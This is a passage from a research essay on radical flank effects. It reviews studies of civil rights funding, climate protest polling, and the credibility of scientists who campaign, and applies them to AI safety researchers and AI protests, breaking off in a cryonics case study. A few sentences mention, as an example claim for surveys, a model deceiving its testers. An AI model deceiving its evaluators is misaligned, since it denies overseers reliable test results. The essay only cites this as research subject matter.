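The experiments recorded what people said within minutes of reading about a protest. Research on real movements can also use financial accounts, turnout figures and laws, and the oldest research on radical flanks is about money. According to Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, Jo Freeman used the idea of a radical flank in 1975 to describe the parts of the American women's movement whose goals differed from those of most of its organisations. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in 1984, in work on the civil rights movement. His later encyclopedia entry, *Radical Flank Effects*, defines it as the harm or benefit that radicals' actions bring to the "reputations and effectiveness" of moderates,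 but his civil rights study mostly measured income rather than either of these.

### Donations to seven civil rights organisations

Haines gathered the finances of seven organisations from 1952 to 1970, counting only outside money, which came from individuals, churches, labour unions, foundations, corporations, clubs and government. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of his book, gives his ranking from most moderate to most radical: the National Urban League, which worked on jobs, training and housing; the NAACP; the Legal Defense and Educational Fund; the Southern Regional Council; Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference; the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE); and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). CORE pioneered the Freedom Rides, and SNCC's students led many of the local sit-ins (NCRP, *Freedom Funders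 and the Civil Rights Movement*, 2023).

Moderate civil rights groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total grew dramatically during the 1960s. SNCC and CORE lost income after 1965. Waging Nonviolence's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (2022) reports Haines's findings that donations grew to between five and seven times their earlier level, that most of the money came from elite white groups, and that moderates received the larger share. Haines concluded that militancy had not caused a general white backlash and that radicals had increased donations to moderates.

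Haines's evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. Morgan notes that Haines had to estimate 46% of the income figures or leave them blank. Haines also named the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims among the radicals who made moderates more acceptable, but neither is among the seven organisations. He treated a rise in moderates' outside income as evidence of a helpful radical flank effect, which assumes part of what he needed to show.

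The timing fits Haines's explanation, but it fits others too. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965, and donors who wanted those laws to work had good reason to pay for lawyers and job training regardless of what the militants did. News of violence against Black Americans could have made activists more militant and donors more generous at the same time. Some of the moderates' gain may also have been money that donors withdrew from SNCC and CORE, in which case the radicals redirected that money without increasing total donations. To separate these explanations, Haines would have needed to compare donors or places that had no radical wing to react to, but he studied a single national movement.

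Jacobin's *How Local Civil Rights Protests Produced an Increase in War on Poverty* (2020) describes research by three social scientists, who found that counties with an active civil rights movement received almost 50% more from the federal anti-poverty programmes of the 1960s than counties without one. The more active the movement, the more a county received. Counties with strong movements may also have been better at applying for grants, so this correlation does not establish that the movements brought in the extra money. The research also compares counties with and without a movement, so it does not show what a radical wing adds.

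### Why the Ford Foundation paid for moderates

The files of the Ford Foundation, then the largest in the world, give some evidence of what donors were thinking, which Haines's totals do not. The Rockefeller Archive Center, which holds the files, reports that grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5% of Ford's domestic programme spending in 1965 to 40% in 1970. The Urban League received by far the most.

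Some of the evidence supports Haines. As riots peaked in 1967 and Black Power groups made new demands, uneasy Ford staff tried to strengthen the movement's moderates to temper its extremes. But Ford had preferred moderates before that. In 1965 Christopher Edley, its first Black programme officer, surveyed the field and judged that neither King's organisation nor CORE nor SNCC could give the movement "reasonable comprehensive leadership". He pressed Ford to act because the Civil Rights Act was new and needed support. McGeorge Bundy, who became Ford's president in 1966, announced that equality for Black Americans was the country's most urgent domestic concern. Fear of the radicals probably increased the grants, but the new law and Bundy's arrival would have increased them anyway.

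Donors may give to moderates because they fear the radicals, without thinking any better of the moderates. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, a Stanford paper on activists who target companies, tested this kind of bargaining in an online experiment. The more harm a confrontational activist could do, the more was on offer to a cooperative activist whose partnership would protect the company. Unlike the contrast effect, this bargaining can raise payments to moderates without improving their reputation, so a rise in donations is poor evidence of a rise in credibility.

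### Friends of the Earth and the motorway protests

Opinion surveys come closer to measuring reputation. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, used surveys of the same people before and after a protest campaign. Just Stop Oil, a British group opposed to new oil and gas licences, blocked the M25 motorway around London from 7 to 11 November 2022 by climbing the gantries above it, often with only one or two people on each. The polling firm YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,741 people on 4 November, and 1,415 of them answered again between 14 and 21 November. The study's moderate group was Friends of the Earth, a large, long-established environmental organisation.

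Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, an increase that Social Change Lab equates to 1.75 million people in its own account, *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) reports a larger rise in support for the organisation, from 50.4% to 53.7%, but Social Change Lab's account shows that these figures measure support for the organisation's goals. The Fund pays for disruptive protest and has an interest in the larger figures. Social Change Lab was not fully independent either, since it had polled for an earlier Just Stop Oil campaign and knew the dates of this one in advance, which allowed it to run a baseline survey. The team registered its analysis plan beforehand and released its data (Ozden and Ostarek, 2023, *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling*).

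The rise alone does not show that the protests caused it, because the COP27 climate summit ran from 6 to 18 November and the team thinks the summit may explain the overall increases. The team instead bases its case for a radical flank effect on differences between people. Those whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more between the two surveys also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth and to identify with it more. Growing awareness was not associated with more support for climate policies, which the team argues coverage of the summit would also have raised.

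If the relation is causal and roughly linear, growing awareness of Just Stop Oil accounts for about a third of the small increase in support for Friends of the Earth. This rough estimate uses the published averages. Awareness rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point went with 0.09 points more support. Average support rose by 0.06 points, of which awareness would explain about 0.02. The protests may have raised support by more than this, because people who already knew the group well could react to the motorway blockades without reporting any change in awareness.

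The link may not be causal. People who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the summit, and either might have warmed them to a familiar environmental charity. In *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss*, a discussion of the April 2022 survey, the researchers said they had ruled out comparing people by their familiarity with Just Stop Oil because there was a clear bias in who hears about it. In November they measured changes within the same person, which removes lasting differences between people but not differences in how much news they followed that fortnight. The survey questions about the two groups also came back to back, and the team acknowledges that this could have sharpened the contrast between them, as the paired descriptions did in the laboratory.

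Without a control group, the effect of the protests can't be separated from that of everything else that happened in those two weeks. Suppose the summit alone would have raised support for Friends of the Earth by 4 points. The observed rise of 2.6 points would then mean that the protests had lowered support by 1.4 points. The surveys do make a collapse in support unlikely, since over 90% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth was no less popular afterwards than before. A slower backlash would not have shown up in the second survey.

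The results also suggested polarisation. Among people who identified little with Friends of the Earth, those who knew more about Just Stop Oil supported climate policies less, while among people who identified strongly with it, those who knew more supported them more. This pattern was statistically clear when the team compared people's overall awareness, but could have been due to chance when it compared changes between the two surveys. A radical group may therefore increase support among people who already identify with the moderates and reduce it among those who don't. That would be a bad trade for safety researchers if the second group included the officials or senior scientists they most needed to convince.

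In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt reports preliminary results from a controlled trial. Her team drew 100 articles at random from mainstream British coverage of disruptive environmental protests and compared 2,573 people who had just read one with 649 who had not. Readers were more likely to name the environment as one of the country's top problems and slightly more likely to support policies such as phasing out new petrol cars. They were less likely to call themselves environmentalists, though the team suspects that some of them meant only that they were unlike the people in the article. Even so, coverage of AI protests could similarly lead readers to accept that AI is a problem but reject the label "AI safety", which researchers share with protesters.

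### Insulate Britain, Just Stop Oil and the news

Insulate Britain, an unpopular group that blocked roads in 2021 to demand government action on draughty homes, drew attention to home insulation. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, cite it as a precedent for their findings on Just Stop Oil. British newspapers ran 106 articles mentioning oil or gas licences in March 2023 and 1,304 in August, an increase that followed a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil. Only 16% of the public viewed the group favourably.

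In a small, unrepresentative survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people (7%) could say roughly what it wanted. Journalists quoted its activists in most articles in April 2022 and in about half as many by June 2023, when they quoted more politicians and angry members of the public. When coverage of the group was heaviest, it focused on the activists themselves, and coverage of oil and gas licences stopped rising with it. Blockades of AI companies could likewise put superintelligence in the news without telling readers anything about how researchers test a model.

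Opponents also deliberately linked Labour to Just Stop Oil. Grant Shapps, the energy secretary, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" because it, too, opposed new licences. In summer 2023 public opinion moved against a ban on licences, mainly among Conservative voters, while Labour and Liberal Democrat voters moved slightly towards one. Berglund and colleagues attribute the shift to the government's arguments about energy security, since so few people knew what Just Stop Oil was demanding. By February 2025 supporters of a ban again outnumbered opponents. Berglund and colleagues conclude that Just Stop Oil was neither effective nor counterproductive with the public, and they describe the survey evidence for a radical flank effect at real events as very small.

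Waging Nonviolence reports that protests by Insulate Britain and Extinction Rebellion also led to a policing law with heavier penalties for peaceful protesters. Such a law affects lawful campaigners too, but people who publish papers would barely notice it.

### Armed groups beside peaceful campaigns

Chenoweth and Schock object that Haines measured a means to an end, and they looked instead at whether campaigns won. Their data cover 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. In 48 of these cases, an armed group was fighting in the same country, either as part of the movement or separately. Of those 48 campaigns, 22 (46%) succeeded, compared with 35 (60%) of the 58 without an armed group. With so few cases, a gap of that size could be due to chance. The gap was wider when the armed group had grown out of the movement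 itself (41% succeeded), though this result too was only weakly significant.

The clearest difference was in participation. After adjusting for the country's population, campaigns with an armed flank drew about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for those without one. Bigger campaigns won more often, so an armed flank may hurt a campaign's chances by discouraging people from joining. The paper warns that the reverse is also possible, since activists could have taken up arms because participation had stayed low.

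*A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns* (2015) links radical flanks to more state repression and lower turnout after that repression. *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2023) reviews the field and finds that organised armed violence appears to reduce a movement's chances of success, while the effects of unarmed violence such as rioting are less clear.

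Studies of American reform movements are more relevant to AI advocacy than studies of armed uprisings or campaigns against dictatorships, but their findings conflict. Chenoweth and Schock cite William Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups between 1800 and 1945, in which the presence of a more militant organisation did not make a less militant one more likely to succeed. Olzak and Ryo, in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, found that a wider range of tactics among Black civil rights organisations made the policies they wanted more likely. But a movement can use a range of tactics, from lawsuits to boycotts, without having a radical wing.

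### Campaign donors and funders of research

Only some of these findings concern the resources campaigns need. Haines, the Ford files, the county comparison and the Stanford experiment deal with money, and Chenoweth and Schock's turnout figures deal with people. The British studies measured opinion and news coverage, and none of those studies reports whether Friends of the Earth gained members or donations.

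Donors to the Urban League could hope to get a milder version of what the radicals wanted, such as jobs and legal rights, and perhaps quieter cities. Alignment researchers do not offer a milder version of a pause, so a foundation troubled by protests outside AI companies would not end them by paying for better tests of models. The companies are more likely to have a reason to fund safety research in response to protests, because they are the targets and can point to that research in reply. Their situation is close to the one in the Stanford experiment.

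The Ford Foundation's grantmaking is the best reason to think that Haines's finding might extend to research. Its staff surveyed a field and chose organisations with long records, as science funders do. They preferred education and research to direct action. Some of the money that followed the civil rights movement went to fellowships and university departments of African American studies, so a foundation can evidently respond to public agitation by funding scholars.

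Ford's experience also shows the risks of such giving. White supremacists called for a boycott of Ford cars over the Ford Foundation's early grants, though the foundation was independent of the company. In 1967 the foundation gave $475,000 to CORE's Cleveland branch, partly to steer a militant group towards what staff called constructive action. The grant paid for a voter registration drive in Black neighbourhoods and made the front page of the New York Times. By 1969 Bundy was defending it in the House of Representatives. A funder who had watched this might well avoid anything associated with a radical group, including research that shared its name.

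Government science agencies are the least like these donors. They usually ask other scientists to judge proposals, so protest would affect them mainly through the budgets and priorities that politicians set. The county figures suggest that public money can follow protest, but that money paid for anti-poverty programmes, which didn't have to convince a panel of researchers of their scientific merit. Even with a larger budget for AI safety, each applicant would still face reviewers who might doubt the field.

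Funders can also change what their recipients work on. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Megan Ming Francis traces how the Garland Fund, the NAACP's biggest funder in the decades before the Second World War, shifted the organisation's focus from lynching to education. A company that paid for safety research to answer protesters would have its own preferences about which dangers the researchers studied, and outsiders who knew about the funding might trust the results less.

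## Public trust in scientists who campaign and in warnings about AI

Experiments on scientists who campaign come closer to measuring credibility than changes in support for a campaign group do, because they ask people how expert, honest and caring a particular scientist seems. An environmental charity can gain supporters after a protest without anyone believing its figures more. Most of these experiments concern climate scientists, who, like AI safety researchers, warn of a danger that few people can check for themselves. But they test scientists who campaign personally, while many safety researchers worry about campaigns that other people run.

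### Scientists who recommend a policy

John Kotcher of George Mason University led the best-known of these experiments, which his team ran in 2014 and published in 2017. In it, 1,235 American adults read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post promoting an interview about his work. Depending on the version, Wilson reported a recent finding, described the risks of climate change, discussed the pros and cons of several policies, called for action without specifying what kind, argued for limits on carbon dioxide from coal-fired power stations, or argued for more nuclear power stations.

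Five of the six posts harmed neither Wilson's credibility nor that of other scientists, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists than previously thought* (2017), the publisher's account of the study. The exception was the call for more nuclear power, though Eos, an earth science magazine, describes the loss as slight. Wilson also named a specific measure in the post about coal without losing credibility, so Kotcher's team suspects that which position he took mattered more than whether he took one.

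Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the result but warned that it was not "a green light for scientists to publicly say or do anything" without considering the repercussions. The experiment's design supports his caution. One of Kotcher's co-authors noted in The Conversation that participants never saw the interview itself, that a single post is easy to ignore, and that Wilson was an older white man who fitted the stereotype of a scientist. The experiment also didn't cover rallies or civil disobedience, so it offers little guidance to a safety researcher considering joining a blockade.

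*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up with 2,453 Americans, helps explain the nuclear result. Each participant read an extract from a newspaper article by Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some read only about the danger. Others also read a mild proposal, such as signs about hand washing, or a divisive one, such as compulsory flu shots every year. Proposing compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. The divisive proposal on severe weather raised it by 0.26 points, and those on climate change and marijuana made no clear difference.

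These results follow the same order as a separate group's ratings of how controversial the four divisive proposals were. Flu shots scored 4.1 out of 5, climate change 3.8, marijuana 3.5 and severe weather 3.2. Four proposals are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that scientists lose credibility only when they back something that many people strongly oppose. A researcher who calls for a pause in AI development might therefore lose a good deal of credibility with people who find the idea outrageous, such as investors in AI companies, but none with people who find it reasonable.

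Taking a position can even make a scientist seem more credible. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026), 996 Dutch adults read a text by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version he kept to the facts, and in the other he said he had removed his own tiles and urged everyone to do the same. Readers found the campaigning professor slightly more credible overall, mostly because he seemed more sensitive. His ratings for expertise, competence and trustworthiness, which may matter more to a researcher, did not clearly change. Readers who worried about climate change tended to rate him higher when he campaigned, while those who didn't worry tended to rate him lower.

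An overall credibility score can hide changes in its parts. Van Sebille and colleagues cite earlier research in the United States and Germany that found campaigning made a climate scientist seem less objective but no less honest. An alignment researcher who reports that a model deceived its testers needs people to believe the test was sound, and seeming objective would help with that more than seeming to care about humanity.

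Safety researchers also face a suspicion of hypocrisy that the fictional scientists in the climate experiments mostly avoided. People trust climate scientists much less if they believe the scientists have large carbon footprints, according to research that van Sebille's team cites. The equivalent in AI would be a researcher who warns about extinction while working for a company that builds the most capable models. Beall's team cites evidence that people trust university scientists more than privately funded ones, but also that they trust speakers who seem to act against their own interests. An employee's warning about an employer's product could therefore lower trust or raise it, and the climate experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger.

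### Scientists who signal a party

Scientists can lose far more credibility by appearing to take a party's side. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024), a working paper published by a research centre at the University of Warwick, analysed the Twitter posts of about 98,000 American academics. Between 2016 and 2022, 44% of them took a side on abortion, climate action, immigration, redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of ordinary American users.

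The team then asked 1,704 Americans to rate invented scientists from 0 to 10. The profiles varied in gender, field, seniority and university, and each included a Twitter biography and a real tweet that signalled the scientist's politics. The table shows how credible participants found each kind of scientist compared with a politically neutral one.

| Scientist's apparent politics | All participants | Democrats | Republicans |
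|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | 11% lower | Similar | 26% lower |
| Moderate Democrat | 7% lower | Similar | 16% lower |
| Moderate Republican | 9% lower | 18% lower | 3% higher |
| Strong Republican | 39% lower | 60% lower | 12% lower |

Participants were also less willing to read an opinion piece by a partisan scientist. A second sample of 2,000 people produced the same main results. In a separate survey of 135 journalists, strongly partisan Republican scientists lost credibility much as they had with the public, while the 5% penalty for Democrats could have been due to chance. Alabrese and colleagues attribute this to the large number of liberal journalists in the sample. A safety researcher who shares the politics of the reporters they talk to might therefore not notice how the same remarks affect other people.

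Institutions can suffer in the same way. The journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The following summer, Zhang told a random half of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). Among Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement, confidence that Nature was well informed fell by 0.85 standard deviations and confidence that it was impartial fell by 0.63. Biden supporters' confidence rose by only 0.11 and 0.05. When Zhang offered everyone articles about vaccines and new Covid variants, 37% of Trump supporters in the control group asked for Nature's, compared with about 23% of those told about the endorsement. Learning of the endorsement had almost no effect on anyone's opinion of the candidates.

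The harm may have spread beyond Nature. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general fell by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, 15% to 25% of the fall in their trust in the journal. Safety researchers fear this kind of harm by association, but Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, found weaker evidence for it than for the damage to Nature itself. Later research strengthens the case that the harm spreads. Pielke, in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, describes three experiments with 6,281 people in which reading journals' endorsements from 2020 and 2024 lowered trust in science among moderates as well as conservatives.

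Donner's theory helps explain why Kotcher found so little harm and Zhang found so much. He places scientists' public statements on a continuum, from reporting facts to urging particular political tactics, and expects the risk of harm to grow as a statement relies more on the speaker's values. Zhang argues that asking people to vote for a candidate lies further along this continuum than recommending a climate policy.

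Trust also depends on what listeners learn about the speaker. When a scientist recommends a safety test for AI, listeners learn what the scientist thinks would reduce the danger, and a voter of either party can agree. But if the scientist endorses a party, its opponents learn that the scientist is on the other side, which gives them a reason to doubt everything else the scientist says. Zhang's results fit this explanation. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who had been sure of one, so people seem to have reacted to new information about the journal and not just to a reminder of politics.

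*Endorsements vs. information* reports a similar contrast in advice about Covid vaccines. In October 2020, an endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, raised Americans' intention to get vaccinated by 5.5 percentage points, with no clear difference between the parties. Donald Trump's endorsement reduced it by 9 points on average and divided people by party.

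This evidence supports the ControlAI employee's advice that researchers should warn about AI and keep quiet about unrelated politics. But two politicians on the American left introduced the superintelligence ban in Congress, and if Republicans come to see it as a left-wing cause, a scientist who endorses it will appear partisan without having mentioned a party. Scientists may also lose trust without making any political statement. In a separate task, Alabrese and colleagues found that Republicans trusted economists less just for sharing research whose conclusions conflicted with Republican politics.

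The 2017 March for Science shows how hard it can be for scientists to avoid seeming partisan when they campaign. More than 100 scientific organisations endorsed the march, and its organisers insisted that it was not partisan. Yet Pielke cites a study which found that liberals' attitudes to scientists improved after the march while conservatives' worsened.

Officials may also penalise non-partisan campaigning. Frank Press, who led the US National Academy of Sciences in the 1980s, told Pielke why the Academy never assessed President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. About 60% of its members had signed a petition against the plan, and Press believed that politicians would therefore dismiss any report it produced, however balanced the committee. This is one man's recollection, but a survey of public trust would not measure this kind of harm. If most leading safety researchers signed a call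 for a ban on superintelligence, a government might still trust their measurements but seek neutral advice elsewhere on whether to impose one.

Scientists seem to overestimate how severely the public will judge them, since the 128 scientists whom Alabrese's team surveyed expected a larger penalty for political posts than the public imposed. Colleagues could be less forgiving, so a safety researcher who campaigns could keep the public's trust and still lose the respect of a hiring committee. Messling, Lu and van Eck interviewed 47 climate scientists for *Advocacy defending science or destroying it*. Some feared that campaigning would lead to accusations of biased research, while others thought that warning the public was their duty and a defence of science's credibility.

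### Whether extinction warnings distract people

Critics of existential risk campaigns often object that the warnings distract from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. A 2023 editorial in Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The objection affects safety researchers' standing because scientists who study present harms have reason to resent safety research if its public advocates draw attention away from their subject.

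Hoes and Gilardi tested this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either the existential risks, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was, and how serious it would be.

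Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms rose by 0.18 points, so worry about one danger may have spread to the other. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones regardless of the headlines.

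One result supported the critics. In the second experiment, participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and the third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce it.

The experiments are good evidence against the distraction objection as it applies to individuals' worries, at least shortly after they read the news, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about biased hiring software, because worry has no fixed total, and the ratings allowed participants to raise both scores. But a research council with £10 million for AI cannot spend the same pound on both subjects, and parliamentary hearings and regulators' staff are limited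 in the same way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open whether the warnings affect funding and regulatory attention.

The argument that warnings about existential risk divert money from present harms needs its own evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates one version of it into two causal claims: that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, and that hype and investment then distract institutions from present harms. The paper suggests that ChatGPT may instead have caused the investment, which then made people worry about existential risk. If so, money could have moved away from present harms after 2022 even if nobody had campaigned. Critics would need to show that particular grants or staff moved because of the warnings, and defenders would need to show that funding for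 existential risk did not come out of work on present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi also did not ask whether participants trusted the people giving the warnings. The rise in concern suggests that participants did not simply dismiss extinction as a fringe idea, which is mildly encouraging for safety researchers. But people can believe that AI is dangerous without knowing that technical safety research exists.

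People may also believe a warning without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children had the most. The researchers work for advocacy and communications organisations and recommend campaigning on those everyday concerns. A campaign about children and chatbots could mobilise more people, but it would give the public little reason to think about alignment researchers.

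### Newcomers and experts at a Harvard book talk

Headlines are much weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares's campaigning for their book. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about the book on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

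The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer was between 40% and 60% before the talk and between 60% and 80% afterwards. Kestin and Soares summarise this as a rise from 50% to 70%, but the jump is that large partly because the answer categories were wide. The average rose by about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

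People who had previously heard less about the subject were more likely to raise their estimate. Of the 15 who had heard only a little, nine (60%) raised it and none lowered it. The proportion who raised it was 39% among people with moderate familiarity and 22% among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments. But if each of the ten experts had the same 22% chance of raising their estimate as people in the group just below them in familiarity, there would be about a one in twelve chance that none of them would raise it. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people surprised by the talk may have decided that they had known little beforehand. That would make newcomers look more persuadable than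 they were.

These experts were probably not typical of AI researchers either. Estimates before the talk did not clearly differ by familiarity, and the audience's average was 50.5%, while the median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. People who attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are likely to be unusually worried, or at least unusually willing to listen. Of the 129 people who completed the first survey, 40 had no matching second one, and some of them may have left because the argument did not persuade them.

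The study had no control group, so the arguments may not explain all of the change. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may give the answers they think are expected, even anonymously, and answering the same question twice can itself make people reconsider. Kestin and Soares could have surveyed a random half of the audience before the talk and the other half only afterwards. Comparing the two halves would have shown the effect of the event without asking anyone twice, though the pressure to agree would remain.

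Soares also had a stake in the result. He co-wrote both the book and the study, gave the talk, and leads an organisation that campaigns on the book's message. This does not make the numbers wrong, and the paper reports the awkward result for experts and acknowledges the self-selected audience and the pressure to agree. But an outside team should repeat the study before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

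Even a well-controlled version would measure belief in the danger, not trust in the people who research it. Public advocacy could convince people that superintelligence would kill everyone, but also damage the credibility of safety researchers at AI companies by persuading the same people that these researchers are wasting their time or helping to build superintelligence.

### How to test the effect of AI protests

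No published experiment appears to have measured whether learning about an AI protest changes people's trust in AI safety researchers. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*, an essay on Europe's protests against genetic modification in the late 1990s, noted that nobody had done significant research even on whether AI protests work.

One experiment could answer most of the question. Researchers would randomly assign a nationally representative sample to read one of five versions of a news article about an AI company and fears of extinction:

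1. The article mentions no protest.
2. It also describes a lawful march for a pause in AI development.
3. It instead describes activists blocking the doors of the company's office.
4. It describes the blockade and quotes a safety researcher who supports it.
5. It describes the blockade and quotes a safety researcher who condemns it.

Comparing the march with no protest would test Leicht's objection to a movement, which Simpson's and Dasch's experiments could not do. Comparing the blockade with the march would show the effect of tactics. The last two versions would test whether researchers can protect themselves by publicly rejecting the protesters. To make the articles realistic, the experimenters could adapt them from real coverage and, as Vandeweerdt's team did, give widely read articles a higher chance of selection.

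Participants would then rate safety researchers' competence, honesty, objectivity and concern for the public separately, and say whether they saw the researchers and the protesters as one group. They would also judge a specific technical claim, such as a report that a model had deceived its testers, and choose whether to read more about it. That choice would measure behaviour, as Zhang's offer of vaccine articles did. A second survey a month later would show whether any change had lasted.

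The sample would have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two versions, at the usual 5% significance threshold, requires about 15.7/*d*² readers per version. Detecting a difference of 0.14, the size of the gain for moderates in Simpson's experiments, would require about 800 readers per version and about 4,000 in total, half the size of the French climate experiment.

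Researchers could not recruit 4,000 ministers' advisers or members of hiring committees, but they could adapt the Warwick method. Because each person in that study rated several invented profiles, it produced useful results from only 135 journalists. The new profiles would describe safety researchers with similar publications, some of whom had signed an open letter, spoken at a march or joined a blockade. Professors would say whom they would shortlist for a job, grant reviewers whom they would fund, and officials whom they would consult.

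## Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology: publicity before research

The history of other fields shows what scientists did when publicists moved into a neighbouring subject, whereas a survey would show how professors say they would treat a colleague who campaigns about AI. Scientists often called their rivals' work unscientific, rejected their papers, or barred them from scientific societies. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn named this behaviour "boundary-work" in 1983. Boundary-work can protect the public from error, but it also protects scientists' own authority and grants, so a campaign may provoke it even if everything the campaigners say is true.

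Luke Muehlhauser wrote Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* in 2017, when the foundation had begun to fund research on the risks of advanced AI and wanted lessons from other young fields. He singled out cryonics and molecular nanotechnology as fields that had grown unusually slowly. In both, promoters attracted wide press coverage before they had done much technical work.

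### The cryobiologists' rule against cryonics

Cryonics is the practice of storing people at very low temperatures once doctors can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that future medicine will revive and cure them. The philosopher Moen (2015) defends the practice in *The case for cryonics*, but claims only a small chance that it could work. Robert Ettinger brought the idea to the public in 1964 with *The Prospect of Immortality*. Cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living things, founded their own society that same year (Society for Cryobiology, *About the Society*), so they were still building a reputation when the press discovered cryonics.

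Much of the story of their quarrel comes from *Cold War* (Darwin, 1991). Mike Darwin was a leading cryonicist who called himself one of the "generals" and warned readers of his prejudices. He quotes letters and minutes, but several of his most damaging stories rest on private conversations.

By Darwin's account, relations between cryonicists and cryobiologists began fairly well. Arthur Rowe, who later liked to compare reviving a frozen person to turning hamburger back into a cow, gave cryonicists practical advice by telephone when they froze a man in July 1968. In March 1969, five cryobiologists sat on the scientific advisory council of the Cryonics Societies of America. Within about a year, colleagues had pressed all five to resign. One, Armand Karow, had listed a cryonics society as a funder of his research on freezing rat hearts. He told Darwin that he had lost a place on the editorial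 board of the journal *Cryobiology* because of the connection.

Darwin also reports that Harold Meryman, the society's president, threatened a manufacturer with a boycott unless it stopped supplying cryonicists with storage vessels. The company gave in, and for nearly a decade cryonicists had no reliable commercial supplier. Darwin's source was a manager at the company who wished to remain anonymous. Darwin also describes a supervisor who threatened to fire an organ researcher over his ties to cryonics and told him he would never get another government grant if those ties became public. Darwin does not name the researcher either, so outsiders cannot check these stories.

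The society's formal actions are easier to confirm. A bylaw that took effect in September 1982 let the society's governors, by a two-thirds vote, refuse or expel anyone who practised or promoted freezing dead people "in the anticipation of their reanimation". The clause was still in the Society for Cryobiology's *Bylaws* (1995). *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (2010), a collection of documents from the website of the cryonics organisation Alcor, reports that about 46% of the society's roughly 395 members voted, and 92% of them approved the bylaw. An even larger majority approved a statement that called freezing the dead "an act of faith, not science". An earlier draft had said that encouraging people to pay for it bordered on fraud, but the society softened the text after Darwin threatened to sue.

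The bylaw allowed the governors to exclude cryonicists but did not require it, and Darwin describes refused memberships but no expulsions. In 1985 the society's board refused to publish two abstracts by cryonicists about experiments on dogs that were unrelated to freezing the dead. According to the minutes, as Darwin quotes them, the board refused because publication would be "detrimental to the Society". A vice-president later said on television that reviewers had found the work unscientific, which does not match those minutes.

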